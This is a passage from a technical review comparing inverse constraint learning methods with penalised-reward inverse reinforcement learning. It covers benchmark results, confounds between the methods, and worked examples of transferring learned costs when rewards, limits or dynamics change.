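The entropy bonus has a weight of zero in these runs, so the argument that entropy makes the optimal policy unique doesn't apply to them. Anwar and colleagues preferred MECL to GACL because of MECL's results on changed tasks, not on the tasks it was trained on.

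### A shared benchmark

Each early paper built its own test tasks, which made results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provided a common set. Five tasks use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and constrain the robot's horizontal position x. Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker must keep x at −3 or above, Swimmer must keep it at 0.5 or below, and a cart balancing a pole must keep it at −0.015 or above. Two more tasks use recorded traffic from German highways. In one, the car must not exceed 40 metres per second, and in the other, it must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

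Liu and colleagues trained the experts with a Lagrangian method that was given the true constraint, and discarded any trajectory that violated it. They scored each learner by its feasible reward (the reward it collects in an episode before the first violation) and its violation rate (the share of episodes with at least one violation). Both scores are necessary because an agent that violates the constraint in every episode can still have a higher feasible reward than one that never does. For example, an agent that earns 1 per step and always violates the constraint at step 900 has a feasible reward of 900, while an agent that earns 0.8 per step for 1,000 steps without a violation has 800.

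Besides GACL and MECL, the benchmark includes a new method, VICRL. MECL learns a single estimate of how permissible each state-action pair is, while VICRL learns a probability distribution over possible estimates. VICRL's agent must satisfy constraints sampled from that distribution, which makes it more cautious where the data are ambiguous. The table gives mean feasible rewards, with violation rates in brackets.

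| Task | GACL | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,478 (0%) | 3,025 (40%) | 3,806 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,214 (0%) | 8,546 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) |
| Pendulum | 0.85 (100%) | 1.02 (73%) | 6.64 (39%) |
| Walker | 28 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Highway, speed | −19.1 (14%) | 0.97 (31%) | −0.90 (24%) |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 2.15 (41%) | 4.60 (31%) |

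These scores don't show that MECL is better than GACL on the robot tasks. GACL earned more reward on Half-Cheetah and Swimmer and broke the constraint less often on both, while MECL earned more on Ant and Walker. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, MECL's score on Half-Cheetah has a standard deviation of 1,365, three times the gap between the two methods. The paper's significance tests compare each method with VICRL, not GACL with MECL.

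A violation rate of zero can also mean that the robot did very little. GACL never broke the constraint on Walker, but it earned only 28, less than a quarter of MECL's score. All three methods did badly on the pendulum task, each averaging less than 10. An agent that balanced the pole on the less rewarding side for a whole episode would earn 10, because the cart earns at least 0.1 per step for up to 100 steps.

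### Why constraint learners looked better

Highway driving provided the clearest evidence in favor of constraint learners. GACL had the lowest violation rates on both highway tasks, but it earned far lower rewards than the other methods because it drove off the road much more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce a policy of much lower value. GACL's low violation rate is also weak evidence of safe driving, since a car that soon leaves the road has little time to exceed the speed limit.

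This may have more to do with the form of GACL's penalty than with penalties in general. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the agent receives a small penalty at every step unless the classifier is certain that its behaviour looks like the expert's. A constant penalty per step does not change which policy is best in a task of fixed length, but it makes an early end more attractive if the agent can end the episode by crashing or falling over. GACL was competitive on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer, which all have a fixed length, and did badly on Walker, the pendulum and the highway, where failure ends the episode. A Lagrangian method is less prone to this problem because its multiplier falls once the expected cost is within the limit. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their scores.

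They also tested demonstrations that break the constraint by making the expert take random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of its trajectories contained violations. GACL was especially vulnerable to this. MECL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. On a set of small grid maps, MECL and VICRL mostly reproduced the expert's policy, though they usually forbade more cells than the true constraint did. These results, together with VICRL's good results on the robots, gave researchers some reason to think constraint learning was worth the added complexity.

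VICRL's results are weaker evidence that the constraint itself helps, because its main innovation is to represent uncertainty about what the expert would allow. A learner could also represent uncertainty about a reward correction.

### Experiments with soft constraints

Gaurav and colleagues compared the same two baselines with ICL, their own method for soft constraints. They measured the mean squared error between the learned constraint and the true one, and how much the learner's visits to states and actions differed from the expert's. Lower numbers are better on both measures, and each number is an average over five training runs.

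| Task | Error: GACL | Error: MECL | Error: ICL | Difference from expert: GACL | Difference from expert: MECL | Difference from expert: ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, stay in middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
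| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

GACL imitated the expert more closely than MECL did on four of the six tasks, and the two were almost equal on a fifth. GACL also had the smaller constraint error on four tasks. Gaurav and colleagues found MECL's poor results surprising, and suggest that it may suit only simple constraints or may need careful tuning for each constraint.

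ICL, also a dedicated constraint learner, beat GACL on both measures in every task. This is the best result for a separate constraint in any of these experiments, but on four tasks the two methods' distances from the expert differ by less than the variation between ICL's own runs. The error measure also favours ICL, because ICL's fixed limit helps set the scale of its learned cost and GACL has nothing that does this.

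ICL also uses a mixture of past policies and a weighting that favours trajectories unlike the expert's. Without these two techniques, it did worse on Grid A and tended to cycle. A method that learns reward corrections could use them too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a constraint.

### The 2024 comparison

Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark's five robot tasks, demonstrations and two scores. They trained every method for 5 million steps with five random seeds, and ran MECL and GACL with the benchmark's code and settings. They averaged results over the last 50 test episodes, divided rewards by the expert's reward, and then combined the results across tasks.

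The paper summarises the results by their mean, median, interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) and optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target score), each with a 95% confidence interval. It plots the scores instead of tabulating them, so the comparison depends mostly on which intervals overlap.

The simplest IRL version, IRL-Base, clips the learned cost to a fixed range and has none of the further modifications. It generally earned higher rewards than MECL, though the difference was not always significant. It also violated the constraint less often, significantly so on three of the four summaries. IRL-Base's rewards did not differ significantly from GACL's, but its violation rate was generally lower.

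The full version, IRL-Plus, adds L2 regularisation, separate critics and periodic resets. It earned significantly more than MECL on all four summaries and had significantly fewer violations on three. It also beat GACL on every summary except the median. The median over five tasks is usually just the score on the third-ranked task, so it is noisy.

The results for individual tasks are less clear. On three of the five, at least one method earned significantly more than MECL with a similar violation rate, while on the other two the intervals overlapped on both scores. Requiring only one method to do better is a generous standard, because the paper tests five versions of the new method and the best of several noisy results will often look good by chance. Hugessen and colleagues note the high variance and make reducing it a priority for future work.

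### Which modifications helped

L2 regularisation made the most difference. Replacing the clipped cost of IRL-Base with an L2-regularised cost increased feasible reward significantly on three of the four summaries. Violations rose slightly, but not significantly. The effect was largest on Walker.

However, this step also replaces the clipped output with a leaky ReLU and drops the rescaling of rewards. The result may support the theoretical argument for a cost that can grow as large as necessary, or it may show only that clipping and rescaling were harmful in practice. Another possible explanation is that the regulariser keeps costs near zero on the expert's data, which reduces any incentive to end an episode early. The improvement on Walker suggests this because Walker is one of the two robot tasks where that incentive could matter.

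Using separate critics and resets together slightly improved most of the summary results, but neither helped alone. Separate critics alone slightly lowered reward and resets alone slightly raised violations, though these effects were mostly not significant. The combination helped noticeably on the pendulum and Half-Cheetah, with high variance.

In the ablation, adding a second critic by itself brought no improvement, so the result doesn't support Hugessen and colleagues' suspicion that the second critic explains part of the earlier success of constraint learners. A Lagrangian method may still benefit from a second critic, because the method's multiplier changes during training.

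### Demonstrations that break the constraint

Hugessen and colleagues also repeated the benchmark's test of unsafe demonstrations, on Half-Cheetah only. They compared IRL-Plus with MECL and GACL when 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one violation. GACL earned no feasible reward at any level. IRL-Plus earned more than MECL at all three, but the difference was significant only at 20%. IRL-Plus and MECL both had violation rates near zero.

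GACL's failure therefore doesn't show that penalised rewards fail in general. The result is still surprising, because adversarial IRL tries to match the expert's behaviour, and an exact match in the 80% case would violate the constraint in 80% of episodes. One likely reason is that the percentages are of trajectories, not steps. A demonstrator that enters the forbidden region for a few steps looks very different from a robot that runs backwards for most of an episode, so the learner still has good evidence that the region should be penalised.

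MECL's near-zero violation rate here is also hard to reconcile with the original benchmark, where it violated the constraint in 40% of episodes on the same task with clean demonstrations. Because the two papers used the same code and their results still differ this much, small advantages for either approach are hard to trust.

### What else differed between the methods

The most serious confound is the algorithm that trains the policy. Hugessen and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC) for their method, while MECL and GACL used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO discards recent experience after learning from it, whereas SAC stores experience, up to a million steps in these runs, and keeps learning from it. Some of IRL-Plus's advantage over MECL may therefore come from SAC.

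Hugessen and colleagues tried to remove this difference by building a version of MECL with SAC. They tested six settings, combining two learning rates for the learned function with three for the multiplier, and trained each for 3 million steps. None performed consistently well across the five tasks. They point out that Kim and colleagues had made a similar method work with SAC, but that method had additional components, including periods of directly copying the expert's actions.

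This failure may show that the multiplier makes training fragile, as Hugessen and colleagues argue. They tuned only one hyperparameter of their own method for each task, whereas earlier constraint learners needed many tuned. But six settings is a small search, and someone with more experience of Lagrangian methods might have found one that worked. A better test would add a multiplier to the cost critic in IRL-Plus and keep everything else the same.

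The comparison between GACL and MECL is closer to a controlled one, because the benchmark runs both with PPO and the same network sizes. Only one of them has a multiplier, but they also differ in how they train the classifier. Neither was consistently better on the robot tasks.

Reported training times also differ. SAC updated its networks after every environment step, and Hugessen and colleagues report about a day and a half for a run with three seeds. Liu and colleagues report two to four hours per seed for the robot tasks. The hardware differed, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a simpler objective doesn't necessarily make training faster.

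Hugessen and colleagues did not compare IRL with VICRL because they were not considering Bayesian methods. In the original benchmark, VICRL earned more reward than MECL on four of the five robot tasks and violated the constraint less often on four. The results of Hugessen and colleagues therefore show that IRL can compete with MECL, the standard Lagrangian method, but not that it can compete with VICRL, the strongest constraint learner on the benchmark.

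### How demanding the tasks are

All five robot constraints are thresholds on a single coordinate, and four of them mostly stop the robot from moving in the easier direction. A robot that learns to run forwards never needs to enter the region between 0 and −3, so a cost function that wrongly forbids this region would score as well as an accurate one. These tasks can therefore show whether a method discourages the wrong direction, but little about whether it has found the true boundary.

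The pendulum task is the exception. The cart earns the full reward of 1 per step only when x ≤ −0.01, but the constraint forbids x ≤ −0.015. The best permitted behaviour is therefore to balance the pole within a band 0.005 units wide, which requires learning the constraint boundary accurately. The original benchmark's methods also did worst on this task, and Hugessen and colleagues single it out as one that still needs better methods. The evidence that the two approaches perform equally well comes mainly from tasks where a rough constraint is good enough.

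These experiments don't establish that the methods learn the same function, because Hugessen and colleagues compare the rewards and violations of trained policies, not the learned costs. They also don't test for equivalence, which would require choosing in advance the smallest difference that matters and showing that the true difference is smaller. With five seeds and high variance, the intervals can overlap even when the methods differ enough to matter in practice.

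"Matches" here means only that, on the task the expert demonstrated, a well-built penalised reward produces policies with similar or better feasible reward and violation rates than MECL. This gives reason to question whether a multiplier is worth the extra effort when the user needs a policy only for that task. It does not show that IRL is the better method, and Hugessen and colleagues explicitly say that they cannot conclude this.

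### Later experiments

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up post by the same authors, trains a small driving robot for 4 million simulated steps with three seeds. It compares the method with plain IRL, with reinforcement learning on a reward designed by people, and with reinforcement learning on speed alone, which is the known reward.

Plain IRL and the designed reward produced robots that mostly stayed in the right-hand lane, as required, but hardly moved. The two methods that used speed as a reward produced robots that drove much further but spent less time in the lane. The robot with the learned correction stayed in the lane longer than the speed-only robot, nearly twice as long on a large loop. The best policy from the small loop was then run on a real robot, which completed a few laps without any special preparation for the change from simulation.

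The experiment shows that a known reward can be very useful in practice, even though it drops out of the IRL game under the assumptions of Hugessen and colleagues' theorem. But the experiment includes no dedicated constraint learner, so it can't show whether a multiplier would have helped the robot stay in its lane.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also uses no multiplier. Its method, SafeQIL, uses a classifier to estimate whether the demonstrators would visit a state. The agent receives the known reward in states that look safe, but a penalty replaces that reward in states that look unsafe. In the two-route example, the agent might receive −1 for the shortcut instead of 10, which has the same effect as a reward correction of −11.

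SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar state in the demonstrations. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar state can then still find it worthwhile to return to safety.

Papadopoulos and Vouros designed this to avoid two problems they see in existing constraint learners. Some learners judge a whole trajectory by multiplying the estimated safety of its steps. If each of 100 steps has a safety estimate of 0.99, the product is only about 0.37, so a trajectory of apparently safe steps looks unsafe. Learners can also make the opposite error, when a large reward outweighs a safety estimate of 0.5 and leads the agent into a state it has little information about.

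The SafeQIL paper compares its method with imitation learning and dedicated constraint-learning methods on tasks with increasingly complex constraints, and reports results in SafeQIL's favour. This comparison is closer to the disputed question than the lane-following experiment, because it tests a method without a multiplier against methods that learn constraints. But SafeQIL is not a simple IRL pipeline. Its advantage could come from the limit on unfamiliar states or from judging steps individually, and neither depends on removing the multiplier.

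IRL and constraint inference can also work together. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) consider several experts who have different preferences but obey the same rules, such as cautious and aggressive drivers on one road. The learner is not given the rewards or the identity of the expert behind each trajectory, so it groups the trajectories and uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for each group. It then searches for states to forbid to all the experts, much as Scobee and Sastry do.

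Shah and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an expert that prefers grass and half from one that prefers rocks. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden to both experts, but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither happened to visit. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, only a threshold on the improvement in fit keeps the search from forbidding too many unvisited cells.

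The paper reports better predictions than existing baselines with a similar amount of computation. But its method uses IRL to infer each expert's reward and a separate search to find the constraints they all share. The experiment therefore supports using the two together, and doesn't test whether one can replace the other when the reward is already known.

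## Reusing a learned cost when rewards, limits or dynamics change

Yue and colleagues warn that a reward correction learned in one task can lead to constraint violations in another, while Hugessen and colleagues write that their method loses nothing when transferring a constraint to a new task. Both claims can be true because they concern different ways of using the learned function after training.

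### Three ways to reuse a learned function

The simplest option is to add the old correction to the target task's reward as a fixed penalty and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum. Yue and colleagues assume this procedure when they analyse IRC. It already improves on plain IRL, which returns the known reward and the correction as a single function. They point out that transferring that function to a task with a different reward makes no sense, because it still contains the old reward.

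Alternatively, the user can treat the learned function as a cost, limit its expected total, and adjust a new multiplier until the policy meets that limit in the target task. Hugessen and colleagues propose solving the constrained problem again in this way, but leave the choice of limit open. Existing constraint-learning methods already do this. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from the Ant robot and solved the constrained problem again for two other agents, a point-like robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints as logical rules, trains a new constrained policy in every test environment.

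The user can also ignore the sizes of the costs and keep only a forbidden set, the state-action pairs with a positive cost. The agent may do anything else, and the user doesn't need to find a multiplier. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* learns such a set directly. It samples trajectories that would have completed the task at a lower task cost than the expert's, and infers that each must pass through something unsafe. It then solves an integer programme for an unsafe set that is consistent with all the safe and unsafe trajectories.

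When Yue and colleagues compare ICRL with IRC, they give ICRL's learned cost a new multiplier in the target task but leave IRC's correction unchanged. Their formal definition of a transferable cost includes the target task's best multiplier. The comparison therefore varies both how a method learns its function and how the user then applies it.

### A new reward or a new limit

The two-route example can distinguish the two. The following calculations don't appear in any of these papers and use only the formula for an agent with an entropy bonus at temperature 1. In the source task, the shortcut gives a reward of 10 and the detour 7, and the expert may take the shortcut in at most 20% of episodes. Adding −4.39 to the shortcut's reward reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly.

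In the target task, the shortcut is worth 12 and nothing else changes. With the old correction, the shortcut is worth 7.61, slightly more than the detour, so the agent takes it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(7 − 7.61)) ≈ 65%.

Now suppose the user treats the same 4.39 as a cost. The expert took the shortcut in 20% of source episodes, so its average cost is 0.2 × 4.39, or about 0.88. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability p has an average cost of 4.39p, so if the user sets the limit at the expert's average, p can be at most 20%. The new multiplier settles at about 1.46, which raises the penalty on the shortcut from 4.39 to 6.39.

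| Use of the learned function in the target task | Share of episodes on the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 4.39 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Cost of 4.39 with a limit of 0.88 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Shortcut forbidden | 0% | 7.0 |

The true constraint allows 20%. The fixed penalty violates it by a wide margin, and the forbidden set loses reward that the agent could have earned safely. All three rows use the same function from the same IRL training run, so the violations in the first row come from how the user applied it.

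A fixed penalty can also be too strict. If the shortcut's reward falls to 8 instead of rising to 12, the old penalty reduces its value to 3.61, and the agent takes it about 3% of the time. An agent that re-solves the constrained problem still takes it 20% of the time, because even at a reward of 8 the shortcut is worth more than the detour.

The limit may also change. Suppose the target task keeps the reward of 12 but allows the shortcut only half as often. A user who re-solves the constrained problem halves the limit to 0.44, and the multiplier rises to about 1.64. A user with a fixed penalty would have to work out that the penalty should now be 7.20, which can't be derived from the correction alone.

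The example also shows why a shared penalty can fail even when the learner knows every reward, as Lindner and colleagues proved in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. An expert who obeys the 20% limit in both tasks behaves as if the penalty were 4.39 in one and 6.39 in the other. No single penalty explains both sets of demonstrations, but a single cost with a separate multiplier for each task does.

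### Whether the user needs the old multiplier

Liu and colleagues object in their survey that turning a corrected reward into a constraint requires λ*, the source task's best multiplier, which the corrected reward r − λ*c does not give separately. Finding λ* means solving the original constrained problem. They still call the approach a worthwhile direction for future work.

But the calculation with the limit of 0.88 didn't use λ*. If the learned cost is λ*c and the limit is the expert's own total of that cost, the constraint in the target task is

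J(π, λ*c) ≤ J(π_E, λ*c),

where the right-hand side comes from the source demonstrations. Both sides contain the same positive factor λ*, so it cancels, and the constraint is the same as it would be with the true cost. The user needs a limit in the same units as the learned cost, which the demonstrations supply. Kim and colleagues set the limit this way during learning, as does *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Nothing prevents a user from doing so afterwards.

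Applying the true cost's limit to a learned cost causes errors. With a learned cost of 4.39 on the shortcut, the true limit of 0.2 allows the agent to take it in fewer than 5% of episodes. If the learned cost were 0.5, the same limit would allow 40%. In Yue and colleagues' example, a learned cost of 0.85 fails because the limit stays at 0.8, which belongs to a true cost of 1. Their expert never enters the costly cell, so the expert's total cost is zero. If that total were the limit, the agent would stay out of the cell in the target task as well, whether the learned cost were 0.85 or 0.01. It would also stay out in some tasks where the true limit allows entry, for example if an attempt to enter succeeded only 70% of the time.

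When something external, such as a regulation, sets the limit, the user needs the cost in its true units. Recovering λ* may then take only one division. If the source constraint is binding, the expert's true cost equals the true limit, so dividing the expert's total learned cost by that limit gives λ*. In the example, 0.88 divided by 0.2 gives 4.39. If the constraint was not binding, the best multiplier was zero and IRL had no penalty to learn. Under a hard constraint, both the learned total and the limit are zero, so the division is undefined, but the scale of the cost doesn't matter then.

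Both the ICRL and IRL routes require solving a constrained problem in the target task, so this requirement doesn't show that going through IRL is more work. Converting an IRL solution also avoids repeatedly solving constrained problems during learning. A better reason for caution is that the limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the expert's behaviour. With 20 demonstrations, the standard error on a true share of 20% is about 9 percentage points, so the agent could easily end up with a limit that allows 30%.

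A year before the survey, Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, reused part of an IRL reward as a constraint. In one of their tasks, a robot carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees, and then must do the same with objects that move differently. The method first learns the expert's overall reward. It then looks for a task reward, built from user-chosen features, whose policy is as close as possible to the overall reward's policy. The rest of the overall reward, with its sign reversed, becomes the cost. For a new task, the user supplies a new task reward and the method solves for a new multiplier.

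Jang and colleagues set the limit to the largest cost of any single step in the demonstrations. They describe it as a limit on every step, but the formula they optimise restricts only the expected cost. Their choice suits hard constraints, where every step the expert takes is safe. In the two-route example, the constraint is soft and the expert sometimes takes the shortcut, so the largest cost in the demonstrations is 4.39. An average limit of 4.39 would let the agent take the shortcut every time.

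### Costs that are never exactly zero

Under a hard constraint, converting a correction requires only the correct set of zero-cost pairs, but a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. If it gives each safe step a cost of 0.01, an episode of 1,000 safe steps has a total cost of 10, and no policy satisfies a limit of zero. The multiplier then rises throughout training, and eventually the penalty for these small errors outweighs the reward.

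The L2 penalty that Hugessen and colleagues prefer makes costs on expert data small but not exactly zero, and their leaky ReLU allows slightly negative costs. Negative costs are especially troublesome after conversion. If 500 harmless steps each have a cost of −0.01, their total is −5, so the agent can visit a state with a cost of 4.39 once and still stay within a limit of zero.

Their simpler baseline clips negative outputs to exactly zero, which makes its costs easier to convert. Dedicated constraint learning methods also have difficulty reaching zero, so Anwar and colleagues use a small positive limit.

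Using the expert's total cost as the limit helps only if episodes in the two tasks are of similar length. If the learned cost is 0.01 per safe step, an expert who takes 100 safe steps has a total of 1. A target task that needs 200 safe steps has a total of 2, so the limit rules out every policy that completes it. A task that needs only 50 steps leaves 0.5 unused, so the agent can commit some real violations without exceeding the limit. A limit on the average cost per step would avoid the mismatch, but it would allow more violations in longer episodes.

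A threshold is often the better solution for hard constraints. The user treats every cost below a small number as zero and forbids everything above it. The largest cost on expert data, which Jang and colleagues use as a limit, is a natural threshold because it permits everything the expert did. However, one careless demonstration can raise it enough to permit a real violation.

### Preferences that look like constraints

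Yue and colleagues describe IRC as treating the known reward as "imperfect" and learning a term to correct it. The correction may be needed because the expert is under a constraint or because the known reward is wrong about what the expert likes, and we cannot tell from the term which reason applies.

Suppose the map also has a permitted long road with a known reward of 5. The road is steep, so the expert values it at only 3 and takes it less often than the known reward predicts. IRL fits a penalty of 2 to account for this. The penalty correctly describes the expert, but treating it as a cost causes problems in a target task where the long road has a known reward of 12 and the other routes are unchanged.

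The expert's total learned cost in the source task is about 0.90, almost all of it from the shortcut. If the user applies that limit in the target task, the agent can take the long road in at most 45% of episodes. The expert would take it in about 76%, because even a steep road is now worth 10. The forbidden set is worse, since it rules out the long road completely. With a fixed penalty, the agent values the long road at 10, as the expert does. The penalty on the shortcut should grow when the shortcut becomes more tempting, while the penalty for steepness should stay the same, but nothing in the correction distinguishes the two.

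ICRL also depends on the known reward, but it makes this mistake less often. Under Yue and colleagues' conditions, an unused route gets a cost only if its known reward exceeds the expert's. The long road's known reward of 5 does not, so a learner that follows those conditions would assign it no cost. But if the known reward overstated the road's value as 8, the learner would infer a constraint, when the expert avoids the road only because of a dislike of hills.

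### New dynamics

When the dynamics change, solving for a new multiplier is often not enough. One reason is potential-based shaping, a way of changing a reward without changing the best policy. Give each state s a potential φ(s), and add to every state-action pair the quantity

φ(s) − γ·(expected value of φ at the next state).

Over a whole episode, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the starting state's potential, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for fixed dynamics and starting states, demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert determine the reward only up to such terms and changes in states the expert has no chance of visiting. Demonstrations leave learned costs similarly undetermined. In Yue and colleagues' formula, every cost that explains the expert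 is the sum of a shaping term and a non-negative multiple of the reward advantage.

If only the reward changes and the limit is the expert's own total cost, shaping terms do not affect which policies satisfy the limit, because they add the same amount to every policy's total and to the limit. A limit fixed at zero does not shift with them, so a shaping term could make it impossible to satisfy.

But the shaping term includes the expected potential of the next state, which depends on the dynamics. Suppose the shortcut is a bridge and there is no discounting. One learner puts the cost of 4.39 on the step onto the bridge, and another puts it on the step off. The two cost functions differ only by a shaping term in which the bridge has a potential of 4.39. In the source task, each policy's total cost is the same under both, so no demonstration could distinguish them.

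When an agent takes the detour in the target task, wind blows it onto the bridge one time in ten. Suppose the true constraint allows the agent to be on the bridge in at most 20% of episodes, and the limit stays at 0.88. If the cost is on the step off the bridge, accidental crossings count towards the limit, so the agent chooses the shortcut in only 11% of episodes and is on the bridge in exactly 20%. If the cost is on the step onto the bridge, accidental crossings don't count, because the agent didn't choose the shortcut. It then chooses the shortcut in 20% of episodes and is on the bridge in 28%.

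Both learned costs are non-negative and use the right limit, so neither precaution helps. The choice between IRL and ICRL makes no difference either. A user who knew that the bridge itself was the danger could rule out the faulty version by making the cost depend only on the current state, but the demonstrations don't contain that knowledge.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a stricter requirement for the related problem of inferring a reward when the constraint is known. The learned reward works in general under new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the expert's up to an added constant. With entropy regularisation, the learner can identify the reward up to shaping terms when there is no constraint, but generally not when there is one, even though the learner knows the constraint.

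A learned cost may still work after small changes in dynamics. Yue and colleagues bound how much performance an agent loses by using a learned cost in the target task, assuming an entropy bonus, enough exploration and the same true constraint in both tasks. The dynamics affect the bound through the angle between the space of shaping terms possible under the old dynamics and the space of those possible under the new. If the dynamics stay the same, the angle and that part of the bound are both zero.

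The other part divides the loss that the new reward would cause under the old dynamics by a constant that shrinks exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and penalised rewards no larger than 1, the exponential factor alone multiplies this loss by almost 500 million. The bound shows which quantities matter but is too loose to certify a particular transfer. Yue and colleagues leave IRC out of this analysis because they regard it as unsafe, but the proof uses only the learned cost and the target task's best multiplier, so it should also apply to a cost that came from IRL.

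Changing the dynamics can also change which states are dangerous. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that ICRL tends to learn a backward reachable tube. *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) defines this tube as the set of states from which, under the worst disturbances, no controls can keep a system from entering a target set, such as a collision, within a given time.

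For a car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, the tube includes every position closer than the stopping distance. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second each second on a dry road, that distance is 25 metres. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second each second, which makes the distance 100 metres. A cost learned on the dry road permits the car to be 60 metres from the wall at that speed, but on ice the car would hit the wall from there even under full braking.

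A larger multiplier cannot fix this, since the learned cost at 60 metres is zero. A forbidden set fails in the same way, though it is the most robust choice when only rewards change. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* reports that its unsafe set generalises across system dynamics, which is plausible if the set describes something fixed, such as the wall, because the agent can then calculate the stopping distance from the new dynamics. An unsafe set that already includes the stopping distance has to be relearned when the dynamics change.

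### Several constraints in one function

So far the expert has obeyed one constraint, but Liu and colleagues' general formulation allows any number, each with its own limit and multiplier. If the expert obeys two, IRL learns the combined penalty λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂, which does not include the separate limits.

Suppose the multipliers are 4 and 1 and the limits are 0.2 and 0.5. The combined cost is 4c₁ + c₂, and an expert who uses up both limits has a total of

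4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.3.

A policy with costs of 0.325 on the first constraint and zero on the second also has a combined cost of 1.3 (4 × 0.325), so it satisfies the combined limit but exceeds the first limit by more than 60%. An agent has reason to choose such a policy when the target task makes violating the first constraint more rewarding. Only the multiplier on the first constraint should then rise, but a new multiplier on the combined cost raises both penalties in proportion.

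This calculation, which again is not in the papers, applies to any method that transfers a single cost. Kim and colleagues' learner satisfies both limits in the source task if their class of costs contains c₁ and c₂. A user who carries a single learned cost into the target task loses that protection, just as with IRL. Hard constraints avoid this problem because a sum of non-negative costs is zero only if each cost is zero.

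Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, avoids merging constraints by learning a set of safe policies instead of a penalty. It represents each demonstrated policy by its expected totals on a list of known features and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. Expected costs are then linear in the totals, so if the demonstrated policies are safe, any policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of theirs is also safe. Each flat side of the hull becomes a separate cost with its own limit. The user can add any new reward and solve the resulting constrained problem.

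In the example with two constraints, suppose the features are the two costs. Four experts with costs of (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5) form the corners of a rectangle, and the learner can recover both limits from its sides. The policy with costs of (0.325, 0) lies outside the rectangle, so the agent cannot choose it. The learner doesn't need to know the experts' rewards, and the experts need only be safe, not optimal.

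However, CoCoRL needs varied demonstrations. With only one expert, the hull is a single point, and the agent can only match that expert's totals. Lindner and colleagues prove that the reward lost to this caution disappears as more demonstrations arrive, if the experts are close to optimal and the new rewards resemble theirs. The number of corners the demonstrations may have to cover grows quickly with the number of features. The safety guarantee also assumes the dynamics stay the same.

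### What a constraint adds to a penalty

A fixed penalty of 4.39 correctly describes an expert who pays a toll rather than following a rule, as in the path example. That expert also takes the shortcut 20% of the time in the source task, and 65% of the time when the shortcut's reward rises to 12.

A description of an expert who obeys the 20% rule needs a limit on total cost and a restriction on the sign of the cost, so that good behaviour in one place cannot offset a violation elsewhere. It also needs a rule for new tasks, which is to keep the limit and solve again for the multiplier. The user can add these to a function learned by ordinary IRL, as Hugessen and colleagues suggest, without running ICRL's constrained training loop. But they remain assumptions about the expert, and demonstrations from a single task cannot confirm them. Observing the same expert in a second task with a different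 reward could confirm them, because the two explanations then predict different behaviour.

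## Experiments in which the task changes after learning

Yue and colleagues note that most papers on ICRL test a learned constraint only in the environment where the expert demonstrated it. The few that change the task found opposite failures for functions learned without a multiplier. Yue and colleagues' agents broke the constraint, while Anwar and colleagues' agents obeyed it but hardly did the task. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team reused the learned function.

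### Four gridworlds

Yue and colleagues use four maps of seven by seven cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can move in eight directions, and has to reach a goal in another corner without entering forbidden cells, each with a true cost of 1. Only the goal gives a reward, which is 1 in the source tasks and 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively in the target tasks for the four maps. The agent makes a random move 5% of the time in the source tasks and 10% of the time in the target tasks. The discount factor is 0.7. They plot averages over three random seeds but do not tabulate them.

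In the source tasks, IRC's rewards and costs settle sooner than ICRL's. In the target tasks, agents that use IRC's transferred correction keep incurring costs above zero. Agents that use ICRL's transferred cost functions reach zero violations, and their rewards approach the expert's.

But as in their theory, Yue and colleagues add the old correction to the new reward unchanged and use only the ICRL cost as a constraint. They describe no run in which they treat the correction as a cost and solve for a new multiplier, so the experiment does not test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal to reuse the learned function as a constraint.

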